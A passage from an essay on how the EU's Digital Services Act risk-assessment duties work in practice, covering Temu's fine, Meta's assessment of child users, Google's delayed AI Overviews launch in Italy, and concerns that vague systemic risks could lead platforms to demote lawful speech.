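Critics of compulsory assessment expect documents like Temu's first one, because a company can describe the risks of online shopping at length without examining its own recommender. The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes read these assessments closely enough to object. But a better assessment may not mean a safer service. Within about three weeks of accepting Temu's new plan, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu was also doing too little about illegal products. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, writes that when Temu punished a shop, the trader behind it could continue selling through others, and that test reports on products often went unchecked. The DSA's separate duty to reduce risks lets the Commission punish these failures as well.

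Companies also assess their own systems, at least at first. They choose how to define and measure a risk, and they pay the auditors. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* treats risk management as a political contest in which companies can promote their own interests. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) finds gaps in the first report on systemic risks by the board of European regulators.

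The Commission has shown that it can challenge a company's account when there is independent evidence. It called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not given enough weight to outside evidence on how many such children use Facebook and Instagram. Sarah K, whose organisation campaigns against harmful content on these platforms, sees this as a sign that assessments are becoming a real tool of accountability. That seems fair for harms that outsiders can measure. It is much less clear how the Commission would challenge a company's account of health advice in private conversations, where the company holds nearly all the evidence.

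Such duties need not take long to meet, though critics also commonly complain that they deprive Europeans of new products. Italy got AI Overviews ten months after the United States, but the DSA was not necessarily the reason, since privacy law, translation and ordinary caution can also delay a launch. The delay kept useful summaries from Italians, but it also meant they avoided the period when Google was recommending that people eat rocks and put glue on pizza. A company can also ignore the duty altogether, as TikTok did when it launched in France and Spain.

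### Vague risks and lawful speech

The objection about free speech is harder to answer. The DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* calls the concept of systemic risk "elusive" and says it leaves much room for interpretation. Almost any heated argument could have "negative effects on civic discourse". The easiest way for a platform to reduce that risk may be to show people less political content, which Facebook began doing for its own reasons in 2021.

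The DSA guards against this by requiring companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures, and it treats removing too much as a risk in its own right. But a platform can demote lawful posts without removing them, and the people who wrote them may never notice. A regulator would need to see what the platform demoted and decide how much attention those posts deserved, a question that fair-ranking researchers have found difficult.

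The danger to speech is smaller when regulators focus on design. Ending TikTok Lite's rewards removed no videos and silenced nobody. Fines over unsafe products and preliminary findings about autoplay also have little effect on which opinions people may read. Requiring a platform to change its recommender comes closer to regulating speech, because any change in ranking gives some posts more readers and others fewer.
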